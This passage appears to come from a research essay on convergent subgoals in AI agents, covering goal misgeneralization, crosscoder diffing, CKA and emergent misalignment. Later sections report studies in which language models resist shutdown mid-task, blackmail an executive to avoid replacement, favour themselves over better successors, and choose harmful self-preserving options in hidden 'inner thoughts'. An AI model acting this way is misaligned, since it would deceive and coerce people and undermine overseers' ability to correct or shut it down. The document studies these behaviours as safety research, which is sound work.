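The best evidence of a gap between the two comes from a game of keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

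The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and kept trying until the episode ended, leaving chests unopened.

With 10 keys and 5 chests, a planner would collect at most 5 keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it received reward. While keys were scarce, this did little harm. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point with a reward that counts keys as well as chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent trained on this reward would collect some keys too early but still open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys it can't use.

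*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps and another on episodes of 200 steps. In longer episodes, the first agent collected more shields and fewer apples than the second. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps. So training can correct an excessive subgoal, but only if it includes situations where pursuing that subgoal too much lowers the reward.

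The language-model agent studied by Arghal and colleagues was also somewhat attracted to a useless key. When they removed the door from the grid, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. This agent had not learned the task by reinforcement learning in these grids, so the attraction may come from associations in text rather than from a subgoal that training turned into a terminal goal.

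All these results are about behaviour, and nobody has shown that the keys-and-chests agent has a feature for the value of keys, or that agents with other rewards would develop the same one. But the explanation that Langosco and colleagues offer doesn't depend on what the keys are for. Another agent that needed scarce keys to open doors would also come across keys more often than reward, and might also start to overvalue them. Comparing the two agents could then remove this excess value along with the ordinary subgoal of getting keys, and planning would bring back only the subgoal.

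How much this matters depends on the environment, since even a very small shared preference can make the investigator's prediction completely wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an example that has three states:

- The common state is worth 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step.
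- The instrumental state comes next and is worth −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state is worth a large number $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, so an agent with the right reward keeps moving.

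Now suppose the agent values the instrumental state at 0.2 instead of −1. This is only 1% of what it gets for the terminal state. Moving on now earns 20.2 every 102 steps, or 0.198 per step, while staying earns 0.2 per step. The best policy is therefore to go to the instrumental state and stay there forever, which gives the worst possible result under the original reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough, this happens even if the reward mixes in only a little of each state's value, as long as the degree of mixing stays above some fixed minimum.

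Their theorem is about reward functions, not what networks learn, but we can apply it to a comparison of agents. Imagine several agents that each have their own terminal state, reach it through the same instrumental state, and all value that instrumental state at 0.2. Subtracting the average removes the 0.2 from every agent. The investigator sees that each agent values its terminal state and predicts that it will pass through the instrumental state on the way, but all the agents will stay in the instrumental state.

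The example is extreme because the terminal state is hard to return to, while the agent can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely. Where agents can collect their terminal reward often, a small extra value on the means may not change what they do. Marklund and colleagues do cite a case from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must climb a ladder to get a key it needs to complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, and a reward learned from human feedback also gave credit for getting close. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

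They describe how the same mechanism could make an agent avoid being shut down. If its designers want it to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful, and a learned reward may give some credit for them. The agent can keep collecting this credit only if it never finishes shutting down. An investigator who identified shutdown as the terminal goal would instead predict that the agent would finish shutting down.

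### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have trained agents on different rewards, removed the features they shared, and tested whether what was left still revealed survival or resource seeking. Brown and Young used agents trained on different rewards but compared only their behaviour, in mazes with no dangers and nothing to stockpile. The Craftax experiment has dangers, resources, and copies of an agent trained on different rewards. Its transplants show how few weights an agent needs for a new goal, but nobody tested whether the remaining weights contain a subgoal of survival.

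Some environments are suitable for testing the objection, such as the small foraging world of *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), where agents collect resources, avoid threats, manage their energy and decide when to consume what they have. The paper examines whether the agents' internal dynamics encode energy and help to control behaviour. The test would also require several reward functions that make energy useful without rewarding it directly, because otherwise survival would be part of each agent's terminal goal.

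## Comparisons of the internals of language models

Much of the work on comparing networks feature by feature deals with language models rather than game agents. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its developers then train it further (fine-tune it), either on examples of the answers they want or by reinforcement learning. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting model correspond to two copies of a game agent retrained on different rewards. Most of the studies are about what fine-tuning changed, but their methods also determine where a common subgoal would appear in the results.

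### How a crosscoder sorts features

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. The investigator gives models A and B the same text $x$ and records their activations $a^A$ and $a^B$ at some layer. The crosscoder turns both sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and tries to reconstruct each model's activations from that list:

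$$\hat a^A = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat a^B = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^B$$

(leaving out constant terms). Both models use the same feature strengths, but each has its own decoder, the set of vectors $d_i$ that specify what feature $i$ contributes to that model's activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features:

$$\|a^A-\hat a^A\|^2 + \|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

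Afterwards the investigator compares the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, a value near 1 means only model A uses it, and a value near 0 means only model B does.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and the other 99% shared. Anyone looking for subgoals among the shared features would have about 990,000 to search. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation.

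For the warehouse robots, the decoder vectors for "recharge" would have lengths in the ratio 5 to 3, a relative norm of 0.625. Whether this counts as shared depends on the cutoff. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) calls a feature exclusive only if its relative norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the feature must be more than 19 times as strong in one model as in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses a slightly different measure and a looser cutoff. It counts a feature as specific to one model once it is about 1.7 times as strong there, so "recharge" would be right on the boundary. A subgoal that one model represents twice as strongly as the other would count as exclusive under the looser cutoff but shared under the strict one.

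The label doesn't show the difference in strength, but an investigator can still recover it from the relative norm. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does something similar when it compares base models with versions trained to behave well, dividing the shared features into those that the training preserves, amplifies, attenuates or redirects. If training had strengthened an existing subgoal, we would expect to find it among the amplified features.

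The definition also extends to more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores each model by its share of a feature's total decoder norm. With ten agents, a subgoal that all of them represent equally would give each a share of 10%. If only seven represented it, those seven would have about 14% each and the other three would have none. An investigator could therefore recognise a subgoal common to most agents by looking at the individual shares.

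### Matching features by when they are active

When we subtracted the average for three agents that represented the same subgoal along perpendicular directions, most of the subgoal stayed in the specific components. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it treats two features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions in the two networks. If both robots have a feature that becomes active when the battery runs low, one crosscoder feature can represent both, with a different decoder vector for each robot.

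Chaudhari and colleagues separately trained two small language models, one an ordinary network and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models were nearly perpendicular. They conclude that the method overestimates shared structure when the models differ a lot. This may be right, but low alignment is weak evidence for it, because separately trained networks have no particular reason to use the same directions. Given this result, a crosscoder may still classify a common subgoal as shared when the agents are trained separately.

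A subgoal that two agents share can be missing from a crosscoder's list of shared features if the agents pursue it in different situations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models whose features came from a common pool, and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. When a feature was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder represented it as two exclusive features, one for each model. If robot A recharges at night and robot B recharges whenever it passes the charger, "recharge" could appear twice, once in each robot's list of exclusive features.

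### Why training favours shared features

A crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, far fewer than a large model seems to use. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why most of the features it learns are shared between the models. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in two models. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that uses it. A feature exclusive to one model then improves the total by 2 and a shared one by 4, so when there is room for only one more feature, an exclusive feature needs twice the net improvement in its one model to match a shared one.

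A feature can be more useful by being active more often. In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive features each responded to unrelated things. They reduced the problem by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and applying only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to them. The reserved features represented much of what the models had in common, so the others could better represent differences. They tested this method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features they could interpret as a single concept were related to that behaviour.

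*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* notes that the usual penalty can cause the opposite error, making shared features look specific to one model. It therefore uses a crosscoder that, like several newer methods, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves some features for concepts exclusive to one model. For a feature reserved for model A, it fixes the decoder vector for model B at zero. Errors in reconstructing model B then have no influence on the feature, so they don't push it towards a shared concept during training. The paper tests this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but reserving features shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts. It also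 produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. The paper argues that this is a good trade in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. In a search for common subgoals, mislabelling a shared subgoal as exclusive would even be useful, because the investigator would then examine it.

The paper also compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The reserved places contained a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for narratives favourable to the Chinese government. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen features.

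Another experiment in the paper started with directions in Llama that make it behave in an "evil", "hallucinating" or "sycophantic" way. These were translated into Qwen's activations using only the shared features. Adding the translated sycophancy direction made Qwen flatter users, much as the original direction did in Llama. So the shared features contained enough to produce an unwanted trait in both models, and an investigator who read only the lists of exclusive features would have missed it. This shows that both models can represent sycophancy, not that either is sycophantic by default.

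### Modelling the difference directly

Reserving places may not be enough when the further training was narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that such training often makes small, rare changes to the activations. These changes add very little to the reconstruction error, even when they greatly affect behaviour, so the crosscoder uses its active features to represent what the models share.

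Their method adds a term that concerns only the difference between the two models. If $\Delta$ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the extra term is

$$\Big\|\Delta - \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{non-shared}} z_i\left(d_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

The sum leaves out the 20% of features that Kassem and colleagues designate as shared. Those features still help reconstruct each model, but only the non-shared features can help explain the difference between the models. Kassem and colleagues also have both models write answers to ordinary prompts and then run both models on all the answers, which makes small differences easier to detect.

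Researchers tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. The method found features that controlled the peculiarity in all ten. An adapted version with designated shared features succeeded in six. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the non-shared features had relative norms between about 0.49 and 0.51, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

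The robots share the subgoal of recharging, and their activity along the recharging direction is 5 for robot A and 3 for robot B. Only non-shared features can account for the difference of 2, so the investigator would learn that robot A recharges more than robot B. If both were at 5, the difference would be 0, and the extra term would give no reason to include recharging among the non-shared features. This is close to subtracting the average, and a better method for finding differences doesn't help with a subgoal on which the models don't differ.

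Crosscoders sort even genuine differences imperfectly. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders on the pair, 36 of them with reserved places. When they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the base model chose the right tool 6.8% of the time, averaged over all the crosscoders, up from zero and without further training. It still never produced the required format.

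Shportko and colleagues conclude that some of what reinforcement learning added, roughly the choice of tool, ended up in the shared features, while the format stayed in the exclusive ones. When they penalised the exclusive features, the reconstruction helped the trained model less, which they take as a sign that more of the skill had moved to the shared features. Amplifying one exclusive feature improved the trained model's choice of tools by 65 percentage points, and amplifying 38 shared features improved it by 62.5. The experiments covered only one pair of models, with 40 prompts per setting, and the reconstruction was not a faithful copy of the activations, since it raised the trained model's own score from 19% to 50%. Still, the results suggest that a subgoal learned by only one of two models could partly end up among the shared features.

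### The choice of reference model

Lindsey and colleagues mention that a crosscoder can compare several fine-tuned versions of a model with each other, or compare one of them with the original. For finding common subgoals, this choice matters more than the type of crosscoder.

Suppose developers make two copies of a model and train each on a different reward. The table shows the relative norm that a perfect crosscoder would give a subgoal's feature under both comparisons, for different strengths of that feature before and after training.

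| Strength of the feature | Copy 1 compared with copy 2 | Copy 1 compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 at the start, 4 in copy 1 only | 1, exclusive to copy 1 | 1, new |
| 0 at the start, 4 in both copies | 0.5, shared | 1, new |
| 4 at the start, 4 in both copies | 0.5, shared | 0.5, shared |
| 4 at the start, 8 in both copies | 0.5, shared | 0.67, stronger in copy 1 |

If both copies acquire the subgoal in training, it gets lost among the shared features when we compare the copies with each other, but it shows up as new when we compare each copy with the starting model. If the starting model already had the subgoal and training didn't change it, neither comparison reveals it. If training strengthened it, the relative norm in the comparison with the starting model shows the change, but a strict cutoff still labels the feature as shared.

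For language models, the most relevant case may be the one where the subgoal was present before reward training. The text they learn from is full of people who protect themselves, earn money and try to influence others. A model could already have features for these behaviors when reward training begins, and training on quite different rewards could then draw on the same features.

Comparing with an even earlier model doesn't solve this. If the reference were the untrained network, every subgoal would be new, but so would everything the model had learned about the world, and the comparison was meant to separate the two. Using the starting model as the reference causes a milder version of this problem, because the list of new features still mixes subgoals with what the copies learned about their new tasks. That list is at least short, with a few thousand entries in the comparison of Claude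 3 Sonnet with its base model.

### How similar the models are overall

A widely used measure shows how much two networks have in common without identifying any features. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) looks at how each network arranges the same set of inputs, which inputs it represents as similar and which as different, and compares the two arrangements. Let each row of $X$ contain one network's activations on one input, and let $Y$ contain the other network's, with the average over inputs subtracted from both. Then

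$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the arrangements are identical, even if one network uses rotated directions.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to compare the representations of three models, each with about 8 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. The models had already gone through an intermediate stage of training on mathematics, code and science. CKA was above 0.998 at every layer, whether the inputs were encyclopedia articles, web pages or mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning changed about 95% of the weights by less than 1%.

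The study doesn't compare models trained on different rewards, but we can work out a limit on how much their representations would differ. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so a CKA of 0.998 corresponds to about 3.6 degrees. If two copies each stay within 3.6 degrees of the same starting model, they are at most 7.2 degrees apart, and their CKA with each other is at least 0.992. If reinforcement learning on other rewards changes representations as little as it did here, then the two copies share nearly everything by this measure. This supports the premise that features are alike across agents, at least for copies of one model.

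A high score on centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't show that two copies of a model have nearly the same goals. One of the three models, LLaMA-3.1, solved 43.1% of a set of mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and 64.6% after it, yet the CKA between its activations before and after training stayed above 0.999. CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary the most. Suppose the original activations vary along a single direction, and training adds an unrelated feature with 5% as much variance. CKA then falls only to $1/\sqrt{1+0.05^2}$, or about 0.9988. A feature representing a new subgoal could easily have that little variance. Runwal and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text, which makes a briefly active feature even harder to detect.

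Models that don't share a starting point can also become similar. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small language models from scratch on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained code numbers for the cities and answers to the questions, but not the cities' coordinates. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities and deciding whether two line segments cross.

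Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the angle task produced a curved surface. Even models trained on the same task from different random starts varied considerably. But when each model learned two or three tasks, the arrangements became much more alike, even between models that had no task in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers that Park measured.

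This is good evidence for the comparison method's assumption that knowledge of a common world ends up in the shared component. It also suggests that the assumption may fail if each agent learns only one narrow task, because each may then represent the world in its own way. An investigator could mistake part of that representation for the agent's goal. Most of Park's single-task models did contain the coordinates in a form that a linear model could read out, so they shared the information but arranged it differently.

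Park's models learned to predict text and had no rewards, so the experiment has no subgoals. One proposed explanation for the convergence is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. If that's right, it should apply to anything that all the tasks require, including a subgoal that is worthwhile under every reward. But this extrapolates from maps to subgoals, and this experiment can't test it.

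### Emergent misalignment

The evidence about harmful features is more direct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. This spread from narrow harmful training to broadly harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

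Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Because these models were trained on different data but became harmful in similar ways, we can ask whether the harm has the same internal basis. According to Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar directions associated with misalignment in separately fine-tuned models, and used a direction from one model to suppress the misaligned behaviour in another.

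Nadaf measured how far, and in which direction, three such fine-tunes had moved from their common starting model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The three directions had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for random changes of a similar kind.

To estimate the effect of subtracting the average here, suppose three shifts each have length 1 and the cosine between each pair is 0.9. Their average has length 0.97, and subtracting it from each shift leaves a remainder of length only 0.26. An investigator who compared the three models with each other would see mostly these remainders, which might reflect medicine, finance and sports. Comparing each model with the starting model would show its shift at full length. This is the case in the table where both copies acquire the same thing.

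Haseeb and Tahir looked for a common mechanism in three fine-tunes of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They examined attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. For each fine-tune, they copied the output of one head at a time into the starting model and measured how far this moved its activations in the direction associated with misalignment. Of the 368 heads they ranked this way, three were in the top five for all three models. Random top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

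They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the starting model's output. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

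The heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tune into another, they restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The final tests used only nine prompts, and the answers used to find the directions all came from the medical model, which may make the three models look more alike than they are. Still, replacing the heads had a clear effect in all three models, so it is probably not a coincidence that they share these heads.

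### Did the starting model already have it?

Nadaf argues that the fine-tunes converge because they use something the starting model already contained. To find it, Nadaf had the unmodified model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the instruction described the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the main directions of difference overlapped far more than chance would predict.

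These directions affected emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on harmful advice produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

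The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have taken away the ability to represent any bad character rather than misalignment in particular. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they don't fully explain it. Nadaf measured only one model and cites other work in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across open-weight models.

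The Delta-Crosscoder results fit the idea that the starting model can already produce the behaviour. Kassem and colleagues found a misalignment feature in fine-tunes of two other models, and their method classed it as non-shared. But adding its direction to the starting model's activations made that model misaligned too. "Non-shared" therefore means that the fine-tuned model uses the direction more, not that the starting model lacked it. Investigators need to know both how much the fine-tuned model uses a direction and whether the starting model already had it, because later training can easily bring out a tendency that is present but inactive in the starting model.

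The common starting point also limits what we can conclude about subgoals. Nadaf's three fine-tunes all come from one model, as do Haseeb and Tahir's three. If that model already had a direction for reckless or malicious speakers, any training on reckless advice could strengthen it, and the fine-tunes would share it for that reason alone. A convergent subgoal arises because it is useful, so it should also appear in models with different starting points.

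Broad misalignment also doesn't help with anything these models learned to do, since a model can give bad medical advice without praising dictators. The models learned by imitating examples, not by pursuing different rewards, and the examples all contained harmful advice. On Nadaf's reading, the model treats the bad advice as evidence about what sort of author it is supposed to be, and writes as that author on every subject.

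Emergent misalignment is therefore not an example of a convergent subgoal, but it shows that models trained on different material can share a feature that makes them harmful. An investigator who keeps only what differs between the models would lose most of that feature. A feature for resisting shutdown could be lost in the same way if the models compared had one. With emergent misalignment, the investigator can recover the harmful feature by adding a model fine-tuned on harmless advice to the comparison. In one of Nadaf's tests, a model trained on harmless material from four subjects gave misaligned answers 1% of the time, compared with 26.9% for its harmful counterpart. This remedy is harder to apply to a convergent subgoal, because the subgoal can also be useful for harmless goals.

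## Self-preservation in the behaviour of language models

Several research groups have tested how language models from different developers respond to being shut down or replaced. Behaviour can show whether the models have a common tendency worth looking for, but not whether two networks use the same feature. The tests can't isolate the effect of different rewards, because developers also use different data and safety training, and nearly all large models first learn from similar collections of human text.

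### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

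OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

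Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a simpler explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had orders to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team then rewrote the instructions to specify that shutdown took precedence and that the model should keep running the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The models still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced. Without the clarified instructions, all three also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

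A Palisade researcher agrees that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and says the team never claimed the models had a general drive to survive. But avoiding shutdown to finish a task is still instrumental behaviour. The DeepMind results show that this behaviour depended on an unfinished task and stopped when the models were given clear instructions.

The goal in these experiments also came from the prompt. Two models trained on different rewards might both resist shutdown because both had the same maths problems to finish. Each could work out the subgoal during the task, as the Sokoban agents do with their routes, without having stored it in training. Critics of the DeepMind interpretation reply that this is dangerous enough, since a model without a permanent survival goal could still work out that survival is useful whenever it has a task.

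### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In a study that Anthropic published in June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model worked with the emails of a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Across the scenarios, most models blackmailed someone, leaked information or did something similar when the researchers had removed the less harmful options. Explicitly instructing the models not to do so made this less common but did not prevent it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises the study.

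In one variant of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement had exactly the same goals as the current model. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task, because surviving doesn't help achieve a goal that a successor will pursue at least as well. Some models said they distrusted the claim about the successor, which would give them an instrumental reason to survive. Others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical".

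Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed this study and 18 others. Three reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would generalise beyond the test. They assessed only two studies for self-preservation, the one by Lynch and colleagues and a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, which mainly tested one family of models. Both received "proceed with caution" on all three questions, and the review rates self-preservation "weakly plausible".

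That label describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that self-preservation is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues point out that in the blackmail scenario the model could preserve its goal only by a harmful act, so the test may have measured problem-solving. Role-playing and instruction-following are also possible explanations. Neither study tested slower strategies, such as gathering resources or acting well in advance to prevent a shutdown. The reviewers searched for studies only up to August 2025 and did not assess Palisade's experiments.

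### The same decision from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scores slightly better on average. They did not ask models whether they want to survive, since safety training may have taught models to deny it. Instead, each model made every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends itself in both roles. Since the test scores are identical both times, a model that considers only the company's interests should have a rate close to zero.

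Of the 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5.1-Chat had a rate of 20.3%, while GPT-5.2-Chat, from the same developer, had a rate of 61.3%. Two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model, but one scored 76.6% and the other, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 33.2%. So training after the base model has a large effect on this behaviour, and it doesn't change all models in the same way.

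The bias is common, but it doesn't look much like instrumental reasoning. A model whose goal is to serve the company has no reason to keep itself in place of a better system. It may be arguing for whichever side it is on. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues had the models judge the scenarios as outsiders. The outsiders' decisions mostly matched those the models made as the proposed replacement, and the most biased models departed from them mainly when playing the system in use. However, the replacement was always better on average, so a model playing it would often give the right answer just by arguing for itself, and the check can't fully rule out role-playing.

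The bias also depended on how the prompt described the successor. The bias rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 16.7% when the prompt described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one. In a separate test with real model names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any competitor, including some with lower scores, so its low bias rate may partly reflect excessive deference.

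Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, found an even wider range across 20 models. Each of their 1,000 test cases offers a choice between an ethical action that may lead to the model's shutdown and a harmful one that preserves the model. They asked each model for a "superficial thought" that users would see and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose it in either, but refused to answer about two thirds of the cases.

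Asking a model for a secret thought may suggest that it should have something to hide. When Lu and colleagues asked for only one choice, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the harmful option 4.1% of the time, compared with 45.9% in its inner thoughts. If models share a tendency to preserve themselves, these tests do not separate it from a tendency to play the role the prompt suggests.

### OLMo-3 during training

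Comparing finished models from different developers can't show which stage of training produced a behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training, using checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way) that its developers had released. After learning to predict text, the model was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

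The researchers tested 16 checkpoints: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training, 13 during reinforcement learning, and the final model. Each received the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which test whether a model evades shutdown, hacks computer systems, copies itself, hides unwanted behaviour, strategically appears aligned, or deceives. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour being tested, and the researchers counted answers scoring at least 0.5 as instrumental.

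| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

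Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, the model stopped giving an instrumental response on 13 tasks and started giving one on 3. The average score fell less steeply than the rate, from 0.303 to 0.224, but the drop is statistically significant. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion weights, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end. The researchers did not test the larger model's intermediate checkpoints, so we don't know whether its rate also rose first.

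They also checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the pattern, since 41 of the 76 prompts use overtly harmful language. Wording and context together explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and the final drop did not change when they removed the part of the scores that predicted harmful wording. This check covers only linear effects.

A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of answers on average. Agreement was 75.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 55.3% at step 200, and 88.2% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues call the overall agreement moderate and advise caution about the absolute rates.

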